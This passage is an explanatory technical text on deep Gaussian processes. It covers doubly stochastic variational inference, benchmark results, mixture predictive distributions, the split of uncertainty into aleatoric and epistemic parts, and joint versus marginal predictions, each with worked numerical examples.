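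A bound that can be computed exactly is useful for comparing models. Damianou and Lawrence fitted models with one to five hidden layers to 150 small images of handwritten digits, and the bound rose with each added layer. The number of images whose nearest neighbour in the learned features was a different digit fell from five images with one layer to one image with five layers.

The weakness is that q treats x and f as independent. For example, if f has variance 1 at one data point and the noise has variance 0.01, then under the model x has variance 1.01 and is always close to f. Suitable independent Gaussians are found by minimising KL(q‖p). If both had a variance near 1, most draws would put x far from f, where p has almost no probability, and the divergence would be large. The best independent fit gives x a variance of 0.01, about a hundredth of the correct value, so the second layer receives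 an input with almost no uncertainty.

In this example, the divergence that remains after the best fit is ½ log(1 + r), where r is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. For r = 100 it is 2.3, and it applies to every data point and hidden dimension. It shrinks to zero as r does, so the bound favours a layer that passes on only noise. Salimbeni and Deisenroth report that when they optimised the 2013 objective, the signal-to-noise ratio did tend to zero and layers switched off.

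However, they gave no figures for it, and a conference reviewer of Salimbeni and Deisenroth's paper asked where the comparison with the earlier method was. Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization*, point out that Damianou and Lawrence trained five-layer models successfully. The underestimated variance follows from the mathematics, but it is less clear how often the layers switch off. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) attributes both low variance and poor practical performance to the early methods, without new tests.

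The 2013 posterior also grows with the data, because it needs a mean and a variance for every data point in every hidden dimension. In *Nested Variational Compression in Deep Gaussian Processes*, Hensman and Lawrence (2014) derived a bound that could be split across processors or estimated from minibatches. Salimbeni and Deisenroth object that Hensman and Lawrence kept this bound tractable by choosing a less flexible variational posterior.

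### Keeping the model's own structure

Salimbeni and Deisenroth gave up the closed form. Their method, doubly stochastic variational inference (DSVI), applies the one-layer construction to every layer and leaves the links between layers as they are in the model. Write Fˡ for the function values of layer l at all the data points, with F⁰ = X, and Uˡ for its inducing values. The variational posterior is the product over layers of

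p(Fˡ|Uˡ, Fˡ⁻¹) q(Uˡ), with q(Uˡ) = N(mˡ, Sˡ).

The first factor is the model's exact conditional distribution given the inducing values. All the approximation is in the second factor, which is Gaussian and independent between layers and between the output dimensions of each layer.

DSVI includes the noise between layers in the kernel, so it becomes part of v(x). A reviewer thought this choice was more important than Salimbeni and Deisenroth suggested by calling it notational convenience, because it removes the need for a separate posterior over the noisy values. The 2013 method lost the correlation in that separate posterior.

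Averaging over Uˡ works as in the one-layer case. Given the outputs of the layer below, each layer's function values are Gaussian, with the means and variances given earlier evaluated at those outputs. As in the prior, the top layer's marginal distribution is not Gaussian.

### Following one data point through the layers

All N function values in a layer are correlated, so sampling them together would require an N × N covariance matrix. Salimbeni and Deisenroth avoid this by showing that the distribution of the top layer at one data point depends only on that point's values in the layers below.

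Two data points and two layers are enough to see why. Call the first-layer values g₁ and g₂ and the second-layer values h₁ and h₂. Their joint distribution is

q(h₁, h₂|g₁, g₂) q(g₁, g₂).

To find the distribution of h₁, integrate over h₂ first. Removing one coordinate from a Gaussian vector leaves the mean and variance of the other unchanged. The mean and variance of h₁ are μ(g₁) and v(g₁), which do not involve g₂, so the first factor becomes q(h₁|g₁). Now g₂ appears only in the second factor, and integrating over it leaves q(g₁). Therefore

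q(h₁) = ∫ q(h₁|g₁) q(g₁) dg₁.

The same steps work for any number of points and layers. For data point i in a model with L layers,

q(fᵢᴸ) = ∫ q(fᵢᴸ|fᵢᴸ⁻¹) … q(fᵢ²|fᵢ¹) q(fᵢ¹|xᵢ) dfᵢ¹ … dfᵢᴸ⁻¹.

The superscripts here number the layers. Salimbeni and Deisenroth's printed version stops the product at layer L − 1 and so omits the first factor on the right. Meng and Zhang give the integral with all L factors, as does *Partially Observable Gaussian Process Network and Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference* (Kiroirwal, Pfrommer and Beyerer, 2025).

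The integral has no closed form, but sampling from it is easy. Starting from x, a program draws an independent standard Gaussian number ε for each output of each layer and computes

f̂ˡ = μˡ(f̂ˡ⁻¹) + εˡ √vˡ(f̂ˡ⁻¹), with f̂⁰ = x.

This is the reparameterisation used for network weights, applied to function values, and it gives gradients for every layer's m, S, Z and kernel parameters.

To see the procedure in numbers, use the earlier layer, with its inducing point at 0, as the first of two layers. Give the second layer the same kernel and one inducing point at z = 1, with m = 2 and S = 0.05. At x = 1 the first layer's output has mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.82. Two draws give the following:

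| ε | First-layer output | Second-layer mean | Second-layer variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −0.21 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The first draw lands close to the second layer's inducing point, where that layer's variance is very small, and the second draw lands more than a length scale away, where the variance is large. Uncertainty in the first layer thus changes both the centre and the width of the final prediction. Repeating the pass many times and averaging the final Gaussian densities gives the predictive distribution, which is a Gaussian mixture.

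### Deriving the bound

The bound is the average, under q, of the log ratio between the model's joint distribution and q:

bound = E_q[log (p(Y, F¹, U¹, …, Fᴸ, Uᴸ) / q(F¹, U¹, …, Fᴸ, Uᴸ))].

Salimbeni and Deisenroth's main text omits the logarithm, but the derivation in their supplement includes it. The numerator is the likelihood, a product of p(yᵢ|fᵢᴸ) over the data points, multiplied by p(Fˡ|Uˡ, Fˡ⁻¹) p(Uˡ) for every layer. The denominator is p(Fˡ|Uˡ, Fˡ⁻¹) q(Uˡ) for every layer. The factors p(Fˡ|Uˡ, Fˡ⁻¹) are the hard ones, since they contain N × N matrices that depend on the random values of the layer below. They appear in both numerator and denominator, so they cancel. What remains inside the average is

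Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|fᵢᴸ) − Σₗ log [q(Uˡ)/p(Uˡ)].

Each term in the first sum depends only on the top layer at one data point, so its average needs only q(fᵢᴸ). The average of each term in the second sum is a KL divergence by definition. The bound is therefore

Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ|fᵢᴸ)] − Σₗ KL(q(Uˡ)‖p(Uˡ)).

The bound for a deep Gaussian process has the same form as the bound for network weights, with one KL term per layer. The prior p(Uˡ) depends on the inducing inputs, which are fixed at any given step, not on the sampled output of the layer below. Each KL term therefore has the same closed form as in a single Gaussian process.

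The method is called "doubly stochastic" because each training step is random in two ways. It estimates the sum over data points from a minibatch, scaled up to the full dataset, and each expectation from samples passed through the layers. Both estimates are unbiased. In regression with Gaussian noise, the expectation over the top layer has the closed form given earlier, so only the inner layers need sampling.

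In the two-layer example, suppose the observed outcome at x = 1 is y = 2 and the noise variance is 0.25. The first draw estimates the expected log-likelihood as −0.33 and the second as −3.95. The KL terms, 1.20 and 3.02, do not depend on the draw. An estimate from a single draw can therefore be far from the average, but optimisers can work with unbiased noise. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues say that one sample per data point is usually enough in training, and that predictions can use more.

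Each data point also gets its own random numbers, as in Kingma and colleagues' local reparameterisation trick, so the sampling errors average out as the minibatch grows. Values drawn this way for neighbouring inputs do not lie on one common function. This does not affect the bound, which is a sum over single points, but drawing a whole function requires sampling its values at different inputs jointly.

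Salimbeni and Deisenroth also learn the kernel and noise parameters by maximising the bound. They advise caution because the gap between the bound and the log evidence varies with the parameter values, which biases the values chosen.

### Coupled values, independent functions

Salimbeni and Deisenroth say their algorithm "does not force independence between layers", which is true of the function values. In the two-layer example, a first-layer output of 1.02 goes with a final mean of 2.00, and an output of −0.21 goes with 0.96. The two layers' values at a data point therefore vary together, a dependence that the 2013 posterior removes.

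The joint variational posterior over the inducing values U¹, …, Uᴸ, however, is a product of separate Gaussians. Because the inducing values determine what each layer has learned about its function, the layers' functions are independent of one another under DSVI. Whatever curve is drawn for the first layer, the second layer's distribution over curves stays the same, with a mean of 2 at an input of 1. In the exact posterior, the second layer's curve would depend on the first layer's, because the data constrain only the composition of the two.

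Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues make the same distinction in *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) for a version of DSVI that they extend to branching networks. This version passes uncertainty along the network but drops the dependence between functions. *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* (2019) argues that losing this dependence can push layers towards deterministic functions.

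### What a training step costs

For each data point and each output of each layer, the program has to compute a(x)ᵀ(K − S)a(x), which takes about M² multiplications. If layer l has Dˡ outputs, evaluating the bound on the full dataset costs

O(NM²(D¹ + … + Dᴸ)).

With a minibatch of B points, B replaces N in the cost. Inverting K adds a term of order M³ per layer, which Perlino and colleagues include in their count. The 2017 experiments used minibatches of 10,000 points and 100 inducing points, so for a layer with one output the M³ term is about 1% of the BM² term. With a minibatch of 100 points, the two terms would be equal.

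Salimbeni and Deisenroth timed single gradient steps with minibatches of 10,000. On a graphics processor, a step took 0.018 seconds for one layer, 0.030 for two layers and 0.069 for five. A single layer with 500 inducing points took 0.11 seconds. The inner layers of the timed models had one output each, but those of the benchmark models had up to 30, so the benchmark models were slower than these figures suggest.

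Sampling also removes a restriction on the kernel. Rudner, Sejdinovic and Gal (2020), in *Inter-domain Deep Gaussian Processes*, explain that most earlier methods had to average the kernel over a Gaussian input in closed form, which is possible for only some kernels. DSVI only evaluates the kernel at sampled points. This let them replace the inducing values with features that describe a function over its whole input range, such as its frequency components.

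The bound can also include measurements from the middle of a model. Kiroirwal and colleagues apply DSVI to industrial processes with several stages, some of which have their own sensors. They model each stage as a Gaussian process, and each stage with measurements adds its own expected log-likelihood to the bound. An ordinary deep Gaussian process is the special case with measurements only at the last stage.

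DSVI has become a common default. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues call it one of the most popular variational methods for these models, and the example in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, from the documentation of the widely used GPyTorch library, trains a two-layer model with it. *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation* (2026) proposes an alternative but credits DSVI with substantially improving scalability.

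### The published benchmarks

The main test in the 2017 paper used eight regression datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), each with between 506 and 45,730 data points. Salimbeni and Deisenroth held out a random 10% of the data for testing and repeated this 20 times. They used the same settings for every dataset: 100 inducing points per layer, a squared exponential kernel, 20,000 training steps, and as many outputs per inner layer as input dimensions, up to 30. The inner layers had a fixed linear mean function instead of a zero mean. The table gives the average test log-likelihood.

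| Dataset | One layer, 100 inducing points | One layer, 500 inducing points | Two layers, 100 each | Five layers, 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | −2.47 | −2.40 | −2.47 | −2.49 |
| concrete | −3.18 | −3.09 | −3.12 | −3.13 |
| energy | −1.29 | −0.63 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| kin8nm | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| naval | 6.57 | 7.01 | 6.76 | 6.41 |
| power | −2.79 | −2.75 | −2.75 | −2.73 |
| protein | −2.91 | −2.83 | −2.81 | −2.71 |
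| wine | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

Salimbeni and Deisenroth write that the deepest model is best on five of the eight datasets. Their results support this only against the single layer with the same 100 inducing points, which the five-layer model beats on concrete, energy, kin8nm, power and protein. Among all the models, the five-layer one is best on three datasets (power, protein and kin8nm, where it ties with the four-layer model), and the single layer with 500 inducing points is best on the other five. On boston and naval, the five-layer model scores slightly below the 100-point single layer, but within the standard errors. Adding layers therefore did little harm even on small datasets, and it clearly helped on two of the larger ones, kin8nm and protein.

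The comparisons with other methods are less reliable. A Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer scored below the five-layer model on all eight datasets, but its results came from a 2015 paper by other researchers. Salimbeni and Deisenroth ran another method for deep Gaussian processes, approximate expectation propagation, with hidden layers as wide as the input, whereas its inventors had used hidden layers with two or three outputs. A reviewer noted that the inventors' published scores were higher than those of DSVI on almost all the datasets, and suspected that the wide layers caused overfitting.

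The Rectangles task was designed to separate deep models from shallow ones. Each 28 × 28 image shows a rectangle filled with one picture against a background of another, and the model must decide whether the rectangle is taller than it is wide. With 12,000 training images, accuracy on 50,000 test images was 76.1% for one layer, 77.3% for two, 77.8% for three and 77.9% for four. A single layer with 500 inducing points reached only 76.4%. The sampling error of each figure is about 0.2 points, so the gain from the second layer is clear, but the 0.1-point gain from the fourth could be noise.

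The largest dataset contained a billion taxi journeys in New York, and the task was to predict a journey's duration from nine features, such as the time of day and the pick-up location. The measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, on a million other journeys. The RMSE with five layers was 266.4, which is 21% lower than with a single layer and 100 inducing points, and 19% lower than the 330.7 of a single layer with 500. Most of the gain came from adding the second layer, which reduced the error to 281.4.

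The 2013 posterior would have been impractical at this scale because, with four inner layers of nine outputs each, it would need 72 billion means and variances for the hidden values. DSVI needs about 195,000 numbers for its inducing inputs, means and covariances, and this number doesn't grow with the number of journeys.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth conclude that, for the same amount of computation, adding layers can help much more than adding inducing points. The two-layer taxi model supports this. By the formula for computation, it needs about 100,000 multiplications per journey, compared with 250,000 for the single-layer model with 500 inducing points, and its error is 15% lower. The five-layer model needs about 370,000, so its advantage over the single-layer model comes partly from more computation.

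RMSE measures only the central prediction, while log-likelihood also depends on the error bars. On 700,000 airline flights, log-likelihood rose from −4.63 for the 500-point single-layer model to −4.58 for the five-layer model, and RMSE fell from 25.1 to 24.1. For a Gaussian prediction with a constant, correctly chosen width, that fall in RMSE alone would raise the log-likelihood by 0.04. Most of the 0.05 improvement therefore comes from better central predictions, and little from better-shaped uncertainty.

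In classification, deeper models also did better than single-layer ones, but they did not always beat ordinary neural networks. The HIGGS dataset has 11 million simulated particle collisions, and the task is to identify which ones produce a Higgs boson. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random collision that produces a Higgs boson above a random one that does not. It rose from 0.785 with one layer to 0.846 with five, but an ordinary five-layer neural network had already reached 0.885.

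## Why do samples passed through the layers give a mixture of Gaussians?

To predict the outcome at a new input x*, a program samples its way through the inner layers of a fitted deep Gaussian process, as it does for a training point, and keeps the last layer as a Gaussian. Salimbeni and Deisenroth give the recipe:

1. Sample the inner layers' values at x*, one layer after another.
2. At the last layer, compute the mean m and variance v at the sampled input, but draw nothing.
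3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with fresh random numbers until there are S pairs (m₁, v₁), …, (m_S, v_S).
4. Add the noise variance σ² to each v and average the S Gaussian densities.

The result is

p(y*|x*,D) ≈ (1/S) [N(y*; m₁, v₁ + σ²) + … + N(y*; m_S, v_S + σ²)].

Salimbeni and Deisenroth's own formula describes the function value, so it has no σ². Anyone predicting a measurement has to add it.

Each sample passed through the inner layers gives the last layer a fixed input, and the value of a Gaussian process at a fixed input is Gaussian. The exact prediction is therefore a mixture of these Gaussians over all possible inputs to the last layer. The program approximates this mixture by averaging S of the Gaussians, which introduces some sampling error. Sampling the last layer's value as well would be valid but wasteful, because it would replace a known Gaussian with one random number drawn from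 it.

### Why the average is not Gaussian

A mixture of Gaussians can itself be Gaussian. Suppose the first layer's output g has distribution N(0, 1), and the second layer has mean ag + b and the same variance v for every g. The mixture over g is then exactly N(b, a² + v). The mixture can be non-Gaussian only if the second layer's mean is nonlinear in its input or its variance changes with its input. In a fitted Gaussian process layer, the mean is usually nonlinear and the variance grows away from the inducing points.

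To isolate the effect of the bend, suppose the input g is standard normal and the second layer's mean is tanh(2g), with negligible variance. The density of the output is then the density of the input divided by the slope of the curve. An output of 0 comes from the most probable input, g = 0, where the slope is 2, so the output density is 0.40/2 = 0.20. An output of 0.9 comes from g = 0.74, where the input density is lower, at 0.30, but the slope is only 0.38, so the output density is 0.80. The output has a peak near each end of its range and a trough in the middle, although the input has a single peak at the centre.

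Differences in variance between paths thicken the mixture's tails. Suppose half the paths end with a variance of 0.05 and half with 0.78, the two values in the earlier two-layer example, and all the means are equal. The mixture then has an overall variance of 0.415. The probability of an outcome more than three standard deviations from the mean is 1.4%, about five times the 0.27% under a Gaussian.

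### Four paths

Consider a prediction made from only four paths, with a noise variance of 0.01.

| Path | Mean | Function variance | Variance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The mean of the mixture is (−0.9 − 0.5 + 0.7 + 1.0)/4 = 0.075, and its variance, derived below, is 0.707. A common shortcut is to report a single Gaussian with this mean and variance. The two descriptions agree on the centre and the overall spread but disagree strongly about which outcomes are likely:

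| Outcome | Density under the mixture | Density under the single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.105 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.662 | 0.293 |

The single Gaussian peaks at its mean, 0.075, but the mixture has a trough there, between peaks near −0.82 and 0.94. The mixture has four components but only two peaks because neighbouring components overlap. The mean still minimises the expected squared error, but a chemist who planned for an affinity near it would be relying on a value to which the model assigns low probability.

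The test log-likelihood of such a prediction is the logarithm of the average density, which at an outcome of 0.9 is log 0.662 = −0.41. Averaging the four log densities instead gives −10.2, because path 1 has almost no probability density there. The average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average. The example code in the GPyTorch documentation has a note that the output is a mixture, but it averages the paths' log densities, so the NLL of 0.081 that it prints is an upper bound on the mixture's NLL.

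### Three sources of variance

The variance of the mixture follows from the law of total variance, which states that the variance of y is the average variance within paths plus the variance of the path means. To see why, note that the average of y² along path s is mₛ² + vₛ + σ². Averaging this over paths and subtracting the squared overall mean m̄² gives

Var(y) = σ² + average of vₛ + average of (mₛ − m̄)².

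In the example, the noise contributes 0.01, the average function variance 0.065 and the spread between the means 0.632, which add up to 0.707.

In a deep Gaussian process, the variance within paths includes epistemic uncertainty as well as aleatoric noise. Of the 0.075 within paths, 0.065 is uncertainty about the last layer's function, which more data could reduce, so it belongs with the 0.632 between paths. Together they make up 0.697 of the variance, or 99%. Counting all the variance within paths as noise would overstate the noise more than sevenfold. A smaller error goes in the opposite direction. The noise between layers, which DSVI keeps in the kernels, makes paths differ and so is counted as epistemic, although the model treats it as noise.

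### Intervals from the mixture

No simple formula gives a mixture's 95% interval, but its cumulative distribution, the probability of an outcome below y, is easy to compute. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian,

F(y) = (1/S) [Φ((y − m₁)/√(v₁ + σ²)) + … + Φ((y − m_S)/√(v_S + σ²))].

The interval runs from the point where F = 0.025 to the point where F = 0.975. Since F only rises, a program can find each point by repeatedly halving a range that contains it. The lower end must lie between the smallest and largest of the components' 2.5% points, which here are −1.34 and 0.56. At the midpoint, −0.39, F is 0.41, which is above 0.025, so the search continues in the lower half. Ten halvings locate the end to within 0.002.

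The resulting interval is −1.20 to 1.32. The single Gaussian gives −1.57 to 1.72, which is 30% wider and contains 99.9% of the mixture's probability instead of 95%. Averaging the four components' intervals is a worse mistake. It gives −0.45 to 0.60, which has only a 22% chance of containing the outcome, because averaging the endpoints discards the differences between the paths.

Even the correct central interval includes the trough. The smallest region with 95% probability has two pieces, from about −1.28 to −0.01 and from 0.21 to 1.40. Their total length is hardly shorter than the central interval, but the chemist can see from the gap that a value in the middle is improbable.

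### The same average for a neural network

A Bayesian neural network with Gaussian noise also predicts a mixture, but its components all have the same width. The program samples every weight, including those of the last layer, so each sample fixes the function. Each component is N(y; f(x*), σ²), where f is the sampled network's function, and uncertainty about the last layer adds to the spread of the means.

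This matters only when there are few samples. If four sampled networks had the means in the table above, the mixture would be four narrow Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its density at 0.075 would be below 10⁻⁷. An outcome there would sharply lower the test log-likelihood, mostly because there were so few samples.

One remedy is to treat the network's last layer as the linear model from the first section. If that layer's weights have a Gaussian variational posterior independent of the earlier layers, the program can sample only the earlier layers and compute the last layer's mean and variance exactly. The components then have different widths, as in a deep Gaussian process. Components also differ in width when a network outputs its own noise variance, but that width represents noise in the outcome.

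### Averaging classifiers

For a classifier, the prediction is the average of the class probabilities from the samples. Averaging the scores that the network converts into probabilities would give a different answer. For example, if one sampled network gives log-odds of −1 and another gives 9, their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.9999, which average to 0.63. The average log-odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 0.98, because the very confident network dominates that average.

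To classify inputs, a deep Gaussian process must also turn the function value f into a probability. For two classes, Meng and Zhang use Φ(f), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the last layer's Gaussian has mean m and variance v, averaging Φ(f) over it gives exactly Φ(m/√(1 + v)) for each path. If the four paths above came from such a classifier, their probabilities would be 0.19, 0.32, 0.75 and 0.84, and the prediction would be their average, 0.52.

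The entropy formula given earlier splits a classifier's total uncertainty into the average entropy and the mutual information. Write pₛ for the class probabilities from sample s and p̄ for their average. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of p̄ leaves

average over s of Σ pₛ log(pₛ/p̄), summed over classes,

which is the average KL divergence from p̄ to the individual predictions. It is zero only if all the samples agree. For example, suppose four sampled networks give "binds" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, so that a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the average prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the average entropy is 0.80 and the mutual information 0.20. For a deep Gaussian process, the individual predictions must include a draw of the last layer's value, or the split will count ignorance about that layer as noise.

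The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split in 2018 and Smith and Gal with popularising it. The split also works for regression, where the mixture's entropy needs numerical integration. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends it when the distribution of outcomes has several peaks. If half the sampled functions predict an outcome near −1 or near 1 with equal probability, and the other half predict N(0, 1), every function has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. The spread between means is then zero even though the mutual information is positive.

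### What the entropy split does not measure

Most critics accept the identity but dispute the labels given to its parts. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner who knows nothing about the probability of a positive outcome and spreads belief evenly between 0 and 1. The split assigns 0.28 bits to the epistemic part and 0.72 to the aleatoric part, although one would expect nearly all of this uncertainty to be epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when the learner is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, and such a learner already knows a lot. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information, the measure used for the epistemic part, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

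That is a fair description, but the 0.28 has a definite meaning. Learning the true probability would reduce the average entropy of the next outcome by 0.28 bits, to 0.72 bits. The disagreement is about whether "epistemic uncertainty" should mean how much that knowledge would help predict the next outcome or how much of it the learner lacks.

Two of their other objections are weaker. They find it odd that equally wide beliefs in different places can have different mutual information. The effect is real but smaller than they report. For beliefs uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, they give values of 0.04 and 0.08, while direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043. They also claim that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Entropy is concave, so spreading the belief lowers the average entropy while leaving the entropy of the average unchanged,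 and mutual information must rise. Their example doesn't support the claim because it compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats all three complaints and prefers to split the variance of each class label:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₛ(1 − pₛ) + variance of pₛ.

For the four networks above, this is 0.25 = 0.185 + 0.065. The variance part is the same for equally wide beliefs, but the main complaint still applies to it, because it is 0.083 for a learner who knows nothing and 0.25 for one who is sure the value is either 0 or 1.

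The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty has a separate problem: it depends on the model's current posterior. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of four cases the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains why. It defines irreducible uncertainty as the entropy the prediction would have after unlimited data, which the current average entropy only estimates. For a learner who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, the estimate is 0.72 bits. Unlimited data would leave 1 bit of uncertainty if the coin is fair, and 0.08 bits if it lands heads 99% of the time. The estimate is right on average over coins drawn from the prior, but it can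 be far off for any one of them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also offer a way to choose between variance and entropy. They measure uncertainty by the loss expected from the best available decision, which is the variance for squared error and the entropy for the negative log-likelihood of a stated distribution. A chemist who needs a single number and a forecaster who needs probabilities should therefore use different measures.

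Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the number of samples also restricts how uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. With N samples, some combinations of the two parts cannot occur for any set of predictions, and all of these have an aleatoric part below 1/N bits. Suppose ten networks give an average probability of 99% to one of two classes. Their disagreement is greatest when nine are certain of that class and the tenth gives the other class a probability of 0.1. The aleatoric part is then 0.047 bits and the epistemic part 0.034 bits, or 42% of the total. This maximum epistemic share falls as the ensemble becomes more confident, to 29% at an average probability of 99.9% and 23% at 99.99%.

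Christensen and colleagues proved the shape of this boundary for two classes and conjectured it for more. In their experiments on the same two image datasets, the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest networks, which had about 41 million weights, and rose when they averaged more networks. They say the boundary only partly explains the decline. The epistemic part should be better at identifying images of classes missing from the training data, but in their tests the aleatoric part often did better.

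The mixture is useful only if the samples represent the posterior well. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* analyses deep ensembles in two extreme cases. In the first, training leads every network to the same best predictor, so their disagreement shrinks to zero even if epistemic uncertainty remains. In an experiment, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. In the second, each network is a linear model that starts from random weights with standard deviation α and trains until it fits the data exactly. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover, so the ensemble's variance at an input x* is α² times the squared length of the part of x* outside those directions. Doubling α quadruples the reported epistemic variance without any change in the data.

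Researchers still use mutual information because it works reasonably well for ranking inputs. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but keeps it because it has worked well for choosing which examples to label next and for detecting unfamiliar or misclassified inputs. Those tasks only require ranking the inputs correctly, whereas reporting that "20% of the uncertainty is epistemic" requires the values themselves to be accurate.

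### One input at a time, or a whole function

The mixture formula describes the prediction at a single input. With DSVI, a program can predict each test point separately, with its own random numbers, just as it handles training points. These marginal predictions are correct for the fitted model, but they don't show how outcomes at different inputs vary together.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal chances. A single toss of either coin has a 50% chance of heads, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the first coin and 50% for the second. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin once and stay with it if it lands heads. The marginal predictions are the same for both coins, so they give no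 reason to do this.

The chemist has the same problem when comparing similar compounds. Suppose the four paths above are the predictions for compound A, and compound B scores 0.1 higher in every sampled function. If the program uses the same four functions for both compounds, B scores higher every time, apart from measurement noise. If it draws new paths for B, the two predictions become unrelated, and B's mean is higher in only 10 of the 16 possible pairs.

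A joint prediction requires each sample to be one function evaluated at all the inputs. A Bayesian neural network meets this requirement if the program draws one set of weights per sample and uses it for every input. Monte Carlo dropout meets it only if, within each sample, the same units stay switched off for the whole test set. The local reparameterisation trick does not meet it, because it draws layer outputs separately for each data point.

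For a deep Gaussian process, the direct method is to sample each layer's values at all T test inputs together. This requires factorising a T × T covariance matrix for every layer and path, so the cost grows with T³, and all the inputs must be known in advance. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes an alternative for a single layer. Draw a function f̃ from the prior, draw inducing values u from q(u), and correct the function so that it passes through them:

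f(x) = f̃(x) + k(x, Z) K⁻¹ [u − f̃(Z)].

Suppose there is one inducing point at 0, with the squared exponential kernel used earlier, and that the prior draw has f̃(0) = 0.3 and the draw of u is 1.2. The correction then adds 0.9 at x = 0 and 0.61 × 0.9 = 0.55 at x = 1, and it approaches zero far from the inducing point. In practice, f̃ is a sum of a few thousand random cosine waves that approximates a draw from the prior. Because the functions in DSVI's layers are independent, composing one corrected draw from each layer gives one function drawn from the whole model.

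Drawing whole functions saves the most time when each input depends on the previous output. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* tested this on a simulated neuron with 1,000 time steps, comparing function draws with sampling each new value given all the earlier ones. Both methods reproduced the neuron's behaviour accurately, but 1,000 simulated trajectories took 10 hours with step-by-step sampling and 20 seconds with function draws. Function draws also help with Thompson sampling, a search method that draws a function from the posterior and runs the next experiment at that function's best point. A program can find this point by following the function's gradient, whereas with a set of sampled values it can only choose from a list of candidates.

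Good marginal predictions do not guarantee good joint ones. Osband and colleagues generated random two-class problems from a small neural network so that they knew the true probabilities. They then measured the KL divergence from the predictions to the truth, where lower is better, for one input and for ten inputs together.

| Method | One input | Ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
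| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

When scored on one input at a time, the methods were almost indistinguishable. When scored jointly on ten inputs, the three most popular were no better than a single network, while an ensemble whose members each included a fixed random network, called a "prior function", reduced the loss by about a quarter. Stochastic gradient sampling, which approaches the exact posterior given enough computation, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation. The problems had only two input dimensions, so they were a basic check rather than a realistic test. Performance on a sequential decision task was closely related to the joint scores but not significantly related to the marginal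 (single-input) scores.

Foong and colleagues proved that networks with at least two hidden layers and a mean-field posterior over the weights can match any continuous mean and variance functions, but their proof doesn't cover the covariances between outputs.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) obtains joint predictions with less computation. It gives an ordinary network an extra random input, called an index, and uses the same index for every example in a sample, so each index value defines one function. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) applies the idea to choosing batches of molecules to test. Near-identical compounds can each look excellent, but they will probably succeed or fail together, and only the joint prediction shows this.

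## How many samples are needed, and can sampling be avoided?

Averaging S samples only approximates the model's predictive distribution. The approximation has random error in either direction, and its log-likelihood is also biased downward, which makes the model look worse than it is.

### The error from a finite number of samples

The random error of an average over S samples is the standard deviation of the individual samples divided by √S. Suppose the four paths of the earlier example are the whole distribution, and we draw S paths from them at random. The path means have a standard deviation of 0.79, so the error in the predicted mean is about 0.25 with 10 samples and 0.08 with 100. The density at an outcome of 0.9 is 0.66, and the error in its estimate is 0.22 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 100. Halving either error takes four times as many samples.

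The estimated density is right on average, but its logarithm is not. Let p be the true density, p_s the density under one sample, and p(1 + δ) the estimate, where the relative error δ averages zero. For small δ, log(1 + δ) is about δ − δ²/2. Averaging removes δ and leaves

average reported log density ≈ log p − Var(p_s)/(2S p²).

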